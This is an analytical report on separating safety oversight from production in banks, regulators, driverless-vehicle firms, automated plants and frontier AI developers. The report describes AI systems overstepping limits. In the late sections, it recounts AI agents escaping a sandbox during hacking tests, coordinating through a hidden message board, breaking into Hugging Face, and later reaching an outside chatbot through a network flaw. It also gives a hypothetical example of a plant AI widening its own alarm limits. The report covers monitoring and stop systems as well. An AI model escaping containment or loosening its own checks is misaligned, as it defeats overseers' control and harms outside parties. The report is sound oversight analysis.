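Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested the reporting line directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They had data on 372 US banks, but details of reporting lines for only 85. They compared share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences between the banks, such as size and capital. The ranges below are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published figures.

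| Chief risk officer reported to | Number of banks | Share return compared with the other banks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 7 to 41 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower | 0 to 55 points lower |

These very large effects come from 13 banks. If one of the seven banks in the first row had returned 50 points less, that group's simple average would have been about 7 points lower.

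The result for chief executives is also puzzling. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth will neglect the risk officer's warnings. But at the other 72 banks the risk officer, if there was one, reported to neither the board nor the chief executive. An officer further down the organisation would normally have less influence, so those banks should have done worse still. They had better returns, which suggests that the six banks differed in some other way or were unlucky.

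Aebi and colleagues measured reporting lines in 2006, before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. A third factor could still have caused both, and they found no valid way to rule that out. Their sample consists of large US banks in the same crisis that Ellul and Yerramilli studied, so the two papers are not really separate tests.

Across the 372 banks, having a risk officer on the executive board made no difference, and neither did having a risk committee. Among the 85, those whose committees met more often had higher returns. Banks with more outside directors on their boards did no better, and in some tests did worse. The researchers suspect that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time.

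### Regulators with two jobs

Governments also have to decide whether to separate performance from safety. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, promoted oil and gas development, and collected the government's revenue from it. About a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department announced that it would split up the agency. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency had three conflicting missions. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) observes that the decision implied that separating these jobs earlier would have made the accident less likely.

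Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested whether federal agencies that combined regulation with other work performed worse than other agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored government programmes on how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. If combining the jobs made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for the agencies' budgets and political leanings.

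Agencies that combined regulation with another job performed worse, but apparently not because the other job corrupted the regulation. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, whereas corruption should have made the regulatory scores lower. The scores also showed no clear relationship to the share of its budget an agency spent on regulation. Carrigan considers whether unclear priorities explain the worse performance. About 29% of staff at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere.

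The scores are an imperfect measure. Budget officials awarded them under a Republican president, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored noticeably higher. The 38 agencies also include regulators with any other job, not only those that promoted the industry they regulated, so the comparison is only a loose test of the charge against the drilling regulator.

Carrigan nevertheless argues that keeping two jobs in one agency can be better than separating them, because jobs with conflicting goals may still need close coordination. For instance, the people who decide where companies may drill and the people who set the safety rules both need to understand the same wells. His detailed study of the drilling regulator also examines its budgets, the subjects of congressional hearings, and opinion polls on the environment and economic growth. He argues that political and public preferences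 help set an agency's priorities whatever its internal structure, so a separate safety regulator would also come under pressure if Congress and the public wanted more oil.

According to a review by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, his later book on the subject rejects the claim that such agencies fail simply because their missions conflict. A case study of one agency cannot show what would have happened if the government had split it in 2005, but this one makes the conflicting duties a less convincing explanation of the disaster.

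### Safety departments and accident rates

The most direct evidence would compare accident rates at companies with different kinds of safety department. Provan and colleagues found no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety outcomes. Safety staff may still help, because a simple comparison can easily hide a benefit.

Comparing organisations with and without safety departments can hide the departments' benefit when riskier organisations are more likely to have them. Suppose a safety department prevents 30% of accidents. A dangerous plant that would have had ten accidents a year sets up a department and has seven, while a safer plant without one has four. The plant with the department has 75% more accidents, although the department prevented three. Similarly, in a simple comparison of the banking data, banks with strong risk functions had more bad loans than banks with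 weak ones, partly because large banks with riskier businesses tended to build stronger risk functions.

Serious accidents are also too rare to study easily. If the yearly chance of a disaster at a site is 1% with an ordinary safety department and 0.5% with an independent one, researchers would need about 4,700 site-years of data on each type of department to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The launch failure rates that the Columbia investigators cited were also based on small numbers. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but BP's experience before the Texas City explosion showed that they are a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

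### How much of this applies to driverless trucks?

The Gujarat trial is the best guide for routine measurements against a known limit, such as a truck's braking distance or the range of its sensors. The mine could copy all the trial's measures by having the parent company choose and pay the people who run the wet-ramp tests, have a second crew repeat one test in five without warning, and base part of the testers' pay on how well the two sets of results agree. This would cost little compared with a collision and protect against both laziness and pressure from production.

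This arrangement would do much less to uncover a danger that nobody had thought to measure. Gujarat's auditors worked from a fixed list of pollutants, and the colleges repeated the same measurements in the same way. If both crews at the mine tested the brakes with empty trucks, their results would agree closely but be wrong, and the crews would still earn the accuracy bonus. Some of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs similarly failed on the same inputs, although the programmers were not paid to agree. The problem is worse for driving software that changes every week, because an earlier test may not cover a new fault.

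The auditors in Gujarat were also often dishonest, so there was a lot of false reporting for better incentives to correct. Better incentives would help less with a safety engineer who already wants to report the truth but lacks the data.

The banking studies are closer to this setting because a bank's risk officer works inside the company and has to deal with the people who earn its revenue. They give modest support for making the head of safety a senior, well-paid executive whose committee meets often. They are too weak to settle whether that person should report to the board or the chief executive. They also measured harm as losses to shareholders, but the people endangered by a mine's haul trucks may not be shareholders.

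Carrigan's work applies least directly, because a government agency answers to politicians and sells no product. But his point about political pressure has a counterpart at the mine, where the general manager oversees both teams much as Congress oversees a regulator.

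## How do operators of driverless vehicles and automated plants divide the two jobs?

In March 2018 Uber's driverless-car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager but no experience in safety management, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The division had no safety plan assigning people to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

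On the evening of 18 March one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 72 km/h. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

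Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Operators met such pedestrians routinely, and the test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If somebody had been responsible for the pedestrian requirement, as the braking specialist is for the wet-road figure at the mine, that person could have made sure the programmers knew what the operators knew.

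### Four weakened safeguards

Uber had also weakened four safeguards that might have made up for the software's mistake.

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Why | Effect in Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched it off during automated driving | Its radar could interfere with Uber's | Volvo's simulations suggest it might have prevented the crash or softened it |
| Hard braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by a second, and ruled it out if it could only reduce the impact | False alarms could cause violent braking | The car did not brake hard at all |
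| A second operator | Removed that person in autumn 2017 | A new tablet simplified note-taking, and Uber could run more cars | Nobody else was there to watch the road or notice the phone |
| Video of the operator | Seldom reviewed it | Supervisors mostly looked after somebody reported a problem | Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos |

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had immediately braked as hard as its design allowed, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 30 km/h instead of 63, assuming the brakes responded without delay.

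Uber's engineers had technical reasons for changing the braking, and the company described removing the second operator as an operational decision. Each change made the others more dangerous. By March 2018 the division relied on one person to watch a machine that seldom failed, a task people do badly. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency".

Ryan and colleagues treat Uber as a single actor in their model of the crash, because public documents do not trace these choices to individuals. They cite an earlier study which found that fears for the organisation's survival created pressure to deliver, and that staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. The operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family, so no court examined its share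 of the responsibility.

A separate safety team with stop authority could have kept the second operator until somebody showed that one person would stay attentive. Uber's cameras had already recorded evidence to the contrary. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked the footage infrequently but still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

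The safety team probably could not have made the software recognise every pedestrian, since such mistakes are normal in an experimental system. It could have insisted on keeping other safeguards in place while the software still made those mistakes. Arizona could have insisted on this too, but it did not require companies to submit an application if they tested with an operator on board.

### Uber's new safety department

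Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash. It created a safety department under an experienced safety manager and moved the training and operational safety teams into it from operations, so that they were independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop, but this is weaker than the authority of an offshore oil worker to stop work.

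The division also restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, and removed the one-second delay. When it resumed testing, it limited the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 40 km/h. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might do the most good in the long run.

Uber also began to build a safety management system, a company-wide system for setting safety policy, managing risks, checking that the controls work, and training staff. It expected to finish in 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles. The reorganised division's design was sensible, but there is therefore little evidence of how it would have worked under commercial pressure.

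### Cruise and the video that was meant to speak for itself

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the car's software wrongly classified this as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about six metres, dragging her underneath.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed their report with another state regulator.

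They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. These included people from the legal, government affairs and systems integrity teams who gave the briefings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and the briefers did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

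The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging. They relied mainly on documents from the time and employees' recollections, and did not interview the regulators. Cruise sent the full video to the federal road safety agency within hours, which supports their conclusion. But the lawyers also criticised Cruise's managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Fortune, 2024).

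The briefers already had the facts, so to fix these briefings a separate safety team would have needed a specific duty, such as sending regulators a written account of everything the car did from before the first contact until it finally stopped. The head of safety could sign that account, and press staff would have no power to shorten it. Boeing's certifying staff similarly knew of dangers that no rule required them to report.

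A safety team might also have prevented the dragging. The mine's trucks stay stopped after an emergency until a person has checked the road, and someone at Cruise could have required the same after any contact with a pedestrian. The law firm did not examine Cruise's safety processes, so its report cannot show whether anyone had proposed this rule. No arrangement of teams at Cruise could have prevented the initial collision, when a human driver hit the woman.

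Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (OPB, 2024). By May 2024 GM was closely involved in running Cruise day to day (Fortune, 2024). That November Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

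### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which began as a Google project, was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week by early 2026. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, describes how the company approves new software. Waymo uses twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of a check |
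|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Analyse the risk of any requirement that has not passed its test |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collisions; impeded progress; road rules; pedestrians and cyclists; severe crashes | Compare the software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger |
| Known problems | Worst plausible severity of each bug; risk management; field safety | Escalate any risk that stays above "very low", with a deadline for resolving it |

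"Impeded progress" covers improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars. These annoy passengers, and a car that stops on a fast road can also cause a crash, so both the performance team and the safety team have a reason to measure them.

Each criterion has an owner with the technical knowledge to judge it. A release goes through these steps:

1. The owners recommend targets before the evaluation begins. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and the Safety Board approves them.
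2. Each owner writes a report on the new release and presents it.
3. The steering committee considers all twelve reports together and drafts a recommendation.
4. The Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. It can also limit the weather and roads in which the cars may use it, the miles they may drive, and how quickly it spreads through the fleet.
5. After the launch, other staff monitor the cars. Their findings can lead Waymo to suspend some or all of the service.

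Setting the targets first makes it harder to rewrite a requirement after a release has failed it. But Waymo has no rule that failing a particular criterion blocks a release. Favarò and colleagues say no criterion formally takes priority over the others, although a single event has sometimes blocked a deployment. The Safety Board therefore has more discretion than Google's managers have under an error budget. This discretion helps when evidence is hard to reduce to one number, but it also makes it easier for a persuasive executive to explain away a bad result.

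Releasing software gradually can limit the harm from a mistake. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and a hidden fault raises its rate of injury crashes from one per million miles to three. If engineers take a week to find the fault, a full release causes about four extra injury crashes, while a release to 5% of the fleet causes about 0.2. But the smaller group has a 74% chance of having no injury crashes that week, so engineers also have to watch for near misses and other early signs.

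### Who has the last word at Waymo?

Peña (2026), the chief safety officer, describes the Safety Board in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee. Its members are the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two co-chief executives, so safety and product are both represented at senior level. The board must approve increases in the size of the fleet and the area it serves.

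Waymo has not published how the three settle disagreements. Suppose each independently misses 20% of hazardous releases and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, the error rates used earlier for the two teams at the mine. Three possible voting rules would then give very different results.

| Rule | Hazardous releases approved | Safe releases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any two can approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
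| The chief safety officer and at least one other must approve | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Only the first rule would let the two executives with commercial responsibilities approve a release over the safety officer's objection. In practice, the rules probably differ less than this suggests, because all three people read the same recommendation and may repeat its mistakes.

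Favarò and colleagues do not describe a way for the owner of a criterion to appeal against the steering committee's decisions. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, which helps if a leader already suspects a problem. Product and operations staff take part at every level of the review, so they bring knowledge of the service but are also closely involved in the decision.

Waymo keeps the writing of its safety case more separate. The leaders of the writing team are certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the twelve methods. The owners of the methods check the description for errors, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The German testing company TÜV SÜD has also audited Waymo's safety case programme and confirmed that it follows industry standards. The audit covers how Waymo builds its argument, so it is not a second approval of each release.

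Peña reports that Waymo's cars have had about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would have had over the same distance in similar conditions. This is good evidence about how safely the cars drive, but it cannot show how much the Safety Board contributed, because better sensors and software could have produced the same result under a different board.

### What companies leave out

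Aurora and Gatik, which also develop driverless vehicles, have published frameworks for their safety cases. Uber's former self-driving division is more useful for comparing who held which job at Waymo and elsewhere, because federal investigators described the division's organisation before and after the crash.

| | Uber before the crash | Uber after the crash | Waymo in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior person for safety | Head of operations | Head of a separate safety department | Chief safety officer |
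| Who checked or checks | Operations supervisors, rarely | Safety staff independent of development and testing | Owners of the twelve criteria, and a separate safety case team |
| Way to stop | No formal route described | Any employee could request a suspension | The Safety Board can refuse a release, and monitoring can lead to a suspension |
| Outside check | None required by Arizona | An outside review and a voluntary report to the federal road safety agency | An audit of the safety case programme, and California's regulators |

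Waymo discloses much more than Uber did before 2018, but still too little for an outsider to judge how independent its safety staff are. Neither the paper nor the testimony covers who sets their budget, who decides the chief safety officer's pay, or what happens to an engineer who repeatedly objects. The paper also omits Waymo's targets, so a reader cannot tell how often the Safety Board has approved a release that missed one. It would help to have yearly counts of the releases that were refused, delayed or restricted, and of those that went ahead over a safety objection.

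Outsiders can object publicly to some of Waymo's plans through California's regulators. When Waymo applied in January 2026 to expand its service in the state, San Diego's public transit agency and its taxi advisory committee protested. The regulator's staff asked for more information, and in May Waymo explained how it would keep unaccompanied children from riding and protect passengers when the service broke down. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the expansion in August. However, nobody outside Waymo takes part in its weekly software decisions.

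### Would a law requiring a safety officer help?

When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, American developers could choose whether to file safety reports with the federal government. Only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The investigators wanted the reports to be compulsory and wanted federal officials to evaluate them. In February 2026, Peña asked Congress to require manufacturers to document a safety case. Waymo's published priorities for that law did not include a named safety officer or a safety management system.

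In Europe, UN Regulation 157 and a 2022 EU regulation both require manufacturers to show that they have a safety management system. The first covers cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver, and the second covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both regulations define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline.

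A company could satisfy a law that required only a named safety officer without separating the two jobs. Uber, for example, could have named its head of operations. To make a difference, the law would also have to bar the officer from being responsible for output or delivery dates, give them the power to refuse a release, and make them responsible for what the company tells regulators after a crash. A small developer might need an outside expert for the role, since its engineers may all be building the product.

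### AI in automated plants

Adding AI to the controllers that run a plant's production can weaken their separation from the shutdown system, even if nobody changes the wiring. Nine security agencies in seven countries, including Australia and the United States, give guidance on this in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as power stations and water works.

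Guidance from CISA and its partners on using AI in plants has four principles, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025). The first is that owners and operators should understand the particular risks of using AI in a plant. The others concern whether to use it there, how to govern and test it, and how to build in oversight and safety. The guidance expects owners and operators to manage dangers such as models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. An owner then has to decide which team will handle each danger.

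Drift is hard for a utility team to notice because production may be going well. In a hypothetical example, an AI raises a reactor's output while estimating how much of an unstable by-product the reactor contains. The safe limit is 5%, and the AI aims for 4%. As deposits build up in the pipes, the gap between its estimate and the higher true figure grows by 0.2 percentage points each month. After five months, the by-product has reached the 5% limit, but the screen still shows 4%.

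A safety team could catch this by testing a sample in the laboratory every week. The two teams might agree in advance that operators will take over from the AI whenever the gap reaches half a point. That would happen after about two and a half months, with the by-product at 4.5%. The safety team should pay for the tests, as with the wet-ramp tests at the mine, because otherwise the tests may stop after ten good results.

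Engineers may create a bypass for convenience. Suppose the AI keeps triggering an alarm that slows production, and an engineer lets it adjust the alarm limits to reduce false alarms. The AI could then widen the limits whenever they reduced output. As with the limits in the mine's safety monitor, only the safety team should be able to change the alarm limits, and the shutdown system should not accept any commands from the AI.

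## How do developers of advanced AI models divide the two jobs?

Companies that develop advanced AI models (trained programs such as the one behind ChatGPT) usually have a safety body that advises on releases, but executives who are also responsible for research or revenue tend to make the decision. A model becomes an autonomous control system when a company lets it write code and use tools by itself. This often happens inside the company long before customers can use the model.

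METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are too weak, and that the developers intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. The halting conditions protect people only if somebody is willing to declare the safeguards too weak, so it matters who has that job.

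### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would be revised. Under the framework, a committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members.

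The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can demand further safeguards or halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these powers for the committee when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that monitor the restructuring, quotes the testimony. Kolter added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody at the company had resisted. This testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than a written policy would be, but Kolter did not explain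 what the committee had feared, and two delays are hard to interpret without knowing how many releases it reviewed.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had any staff of their own. As of September, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee has more authority than NASA's shuttle safety staff had, but it may depend just as much on information from the people it oversees.

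At Anthropic, the chief executive and a named safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide together whether to go ahead with a model. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff first write reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. Before going ahead, the two decision-makers inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Complaints about the officer can go to the board.

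Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, took the post in 2024. A chief scientist understands the models better than most compliance officers would, but also has a stake in the research, so requiring two signatures gives less protection than it would if the second signer had no part in building the models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in early 2026 around regular public risk reports.

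Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has staff test for warning signs of dangerous capabilities and prepare a response plan when they find one. Review bodies then approve the plan. These may include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council at Google. In 2025 co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. A council can bring together different expertise, but it can also make it harder to tell who accepted a risk.

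| | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Staff who test the model and draft the response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more review councils |
| Who can overrule | The foundation's board, through its Safety and Security Committee | The board | No named person or body |
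| Whom safety staff report to | Since July 2026, a vice president of research and safety | The policy sets no reporting line | The framework sets no reporting line |

None of these arrangements clearly meets I3, the strictest grade of independence for road vehicles. OpenAI's board committee comes closest on authority, but it apparently lacks the resources.

### OpenAI joins safety to research

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the researchers who build its models. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the teams would report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. Stan notes that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once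 in the previous two years.

Chen's memo, quoted in the critical blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, gave a reason for the change: "we are training models at a much faster cadence", and release cycles have shortened as a result. As with the mine's weekly software changes, a fast schedule favours safety staff who work beside the developers, because they can find a problem during training and help correct it.

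Critics reply that Glaese reports to Chen, whose department trains the models. A dispute between safety and research therefore goes to Chen, who is responsible for both, before it reaches anyone outside research. The faster schedule also gives Chen more reason to settle the dispute in favour of continuing. OpenAI could have embedded its safety staff in research but had them report separately to the chief executive, which would have kept most of the benefit Chen described.

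A second dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers the report and the company's denial. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

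The two sides agree that different people lead the work on different dangers, but disagree about whether a team still exists to connect that work. Specialists who each study one ability could miss dangerous combinations. For example, a model that is only moderately good at hacking may become much more dangerous if it can also improve itself. Jain could provide an overview if somebody under her has time to assemble it. OpenAI had also told reporters in 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so the July change may have been smaller than "disbanded" implies.

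Several other safety leaders left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams, which work to make models behave as their developers intend, were in a messy reorganisation. Whatever the reason for each departure, the company loses someone who knows which earlier warnings went unanswered.

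### The warnings before July's attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models when its agents escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff had seen signs of trouble for about two months. Not For Private Gain reconstructs these events from OpenAI's technical report and presentations by its researchers.

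| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from the hacking evaluation | Responders advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity had crashed an internal service | Staff repaired the service, wiping the message board, and resumed hacking evaluations |
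| Mid-July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, about a week after the attack |

The responders on 27 June had connected the activity to its source. Their advice suggests that they looked for a reason to stop the evaluation instead of asking for evidence that it was safe to continue. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before both shuttle losses by requiring proof of danger rather than proof of safety. One OpenAI employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which fits what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

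OpenAI also has monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on models that staff used in their daily work and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Because of that judgement, a hacking test received less supervision than ordinary office work.

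Nobody has published evidence that the Safety and Security Committee heard about the May or June warnings. Its power to delay a release would have been of limited use anyway, because the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so there was no upcoming launch decision that might have prompted a review. The mine would have the same gap if its general manager approved trucks for the haul road but nobody approved experiments in the workshop.

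### Two pauses and a thirty-minute rule

After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then gradually restored the work. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

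Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Another reason was that on 7 August it had decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to stop development at that level until it had better safeguards.

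In the same announcement, OpenAI changed the rule for responding to alarms. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's new rule matters most for the alarms that nobody can explain quickly. Suppose the system raises 100 alarms, of which 10 are real. After half an hour, the teams have confirmed 3 of the real ones and cleared 60 of the false ones. They are unsure about the other 37, of which 7 are real. If work stops only when somebody has shown a danger, those 7 breaches continue. Under OpenAI's rule, all 37 activities stop, including the 30 harmless ones.

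OpenAI did not specify what happens if the research team considers an alarm false and the safety team does not. One reading of "conclusively" would let any team with doubts force a pause. Giving that power to a single named duty officer would reduce disputes when an alarm comes at night.

In a real case on 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI described the case in its 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

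If that alarm carried the highest priority, the responders exceeded the time limit by about two hours. The monitoring had improved greatly since June, but people still hesitated. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It has since automated the decision for this kind of breach, so work now stops as soon as the monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

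OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new system for such stops. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts on the shared computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built an off switch into an experiment. That resembles the separation between a plant's production controls and its shutdown system. In September, though, people took more than 250 times as long to decide on a stop as the system now takes to carry one out.

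The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored activity uses. If a project uses 1,000 chips to run its agents, monitoring those agents would take roughly 200 more, which researchers could otherwise use for their own work. When one executive runs both research and safety, that executive decides how to divide the chips, so the safety team's share depends on the executive's commitment to it.

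### Reviews before each stage

In its November post, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model, it can reach the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

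OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes structured safety documents for every advanced reinforcement learning run, with a full safety case as a long-term goal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should work out how to produce and review such documents. The Nimrod's safety case showed that the reviewer has to be willing to reject an unfinished argument. OpenAI's plan would be stronger if it named somebody outside research who could reject one.

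Any OpenAI employee can now propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This could expose mistakes that a research manager would prefer to keep quiet, but it only covers problems that have already happened.

### Did the reorganisation cause any of this?

The merger of safety and research became public on 10 July, days before OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company. Most of the mistakes came earlier, so the merger cannot have caused them. A team misunderstood the message board in May, the responders gave their advice on 27 June, and the decision about which tests to monitor was older still.

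The earlier structure was not a good example of separation either, because OpenAI had already placed safety under a research leader once. The attack therefore does not provide a comparison between a separate safety team and an integrated one. Not For Private Gain notes that models at Anthropic and Meta also entered other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them outside a sandbox, although it considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

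Supporters of integration should be equally careful about drawing conclusions from what happened afterwards. OpenAI paused training twice and tightened its rules while safety and research shared a leader, which shows that an integrated organisation can make costly safety decisions. But it did so after a public scandal, when a model had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's own policy. Under that pressure, an organisation with almost any structure might have paused. The case for integration would be stronger if the joint leadership stopped a profitable project because of a warning that outsiders had not heard about.

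Disagreement inside these companies may also be more between ranks than between teams. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios report based on more than 20 interviews about OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to proceed, and some who wanted a pause worried mainly about models that only employees could use. A separate safety department would help such researchers only if it passed their objections to executives. The interviews were with people willing to talk to reporters, so they don't measure how many colleagues agreed.

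### What European rules expect

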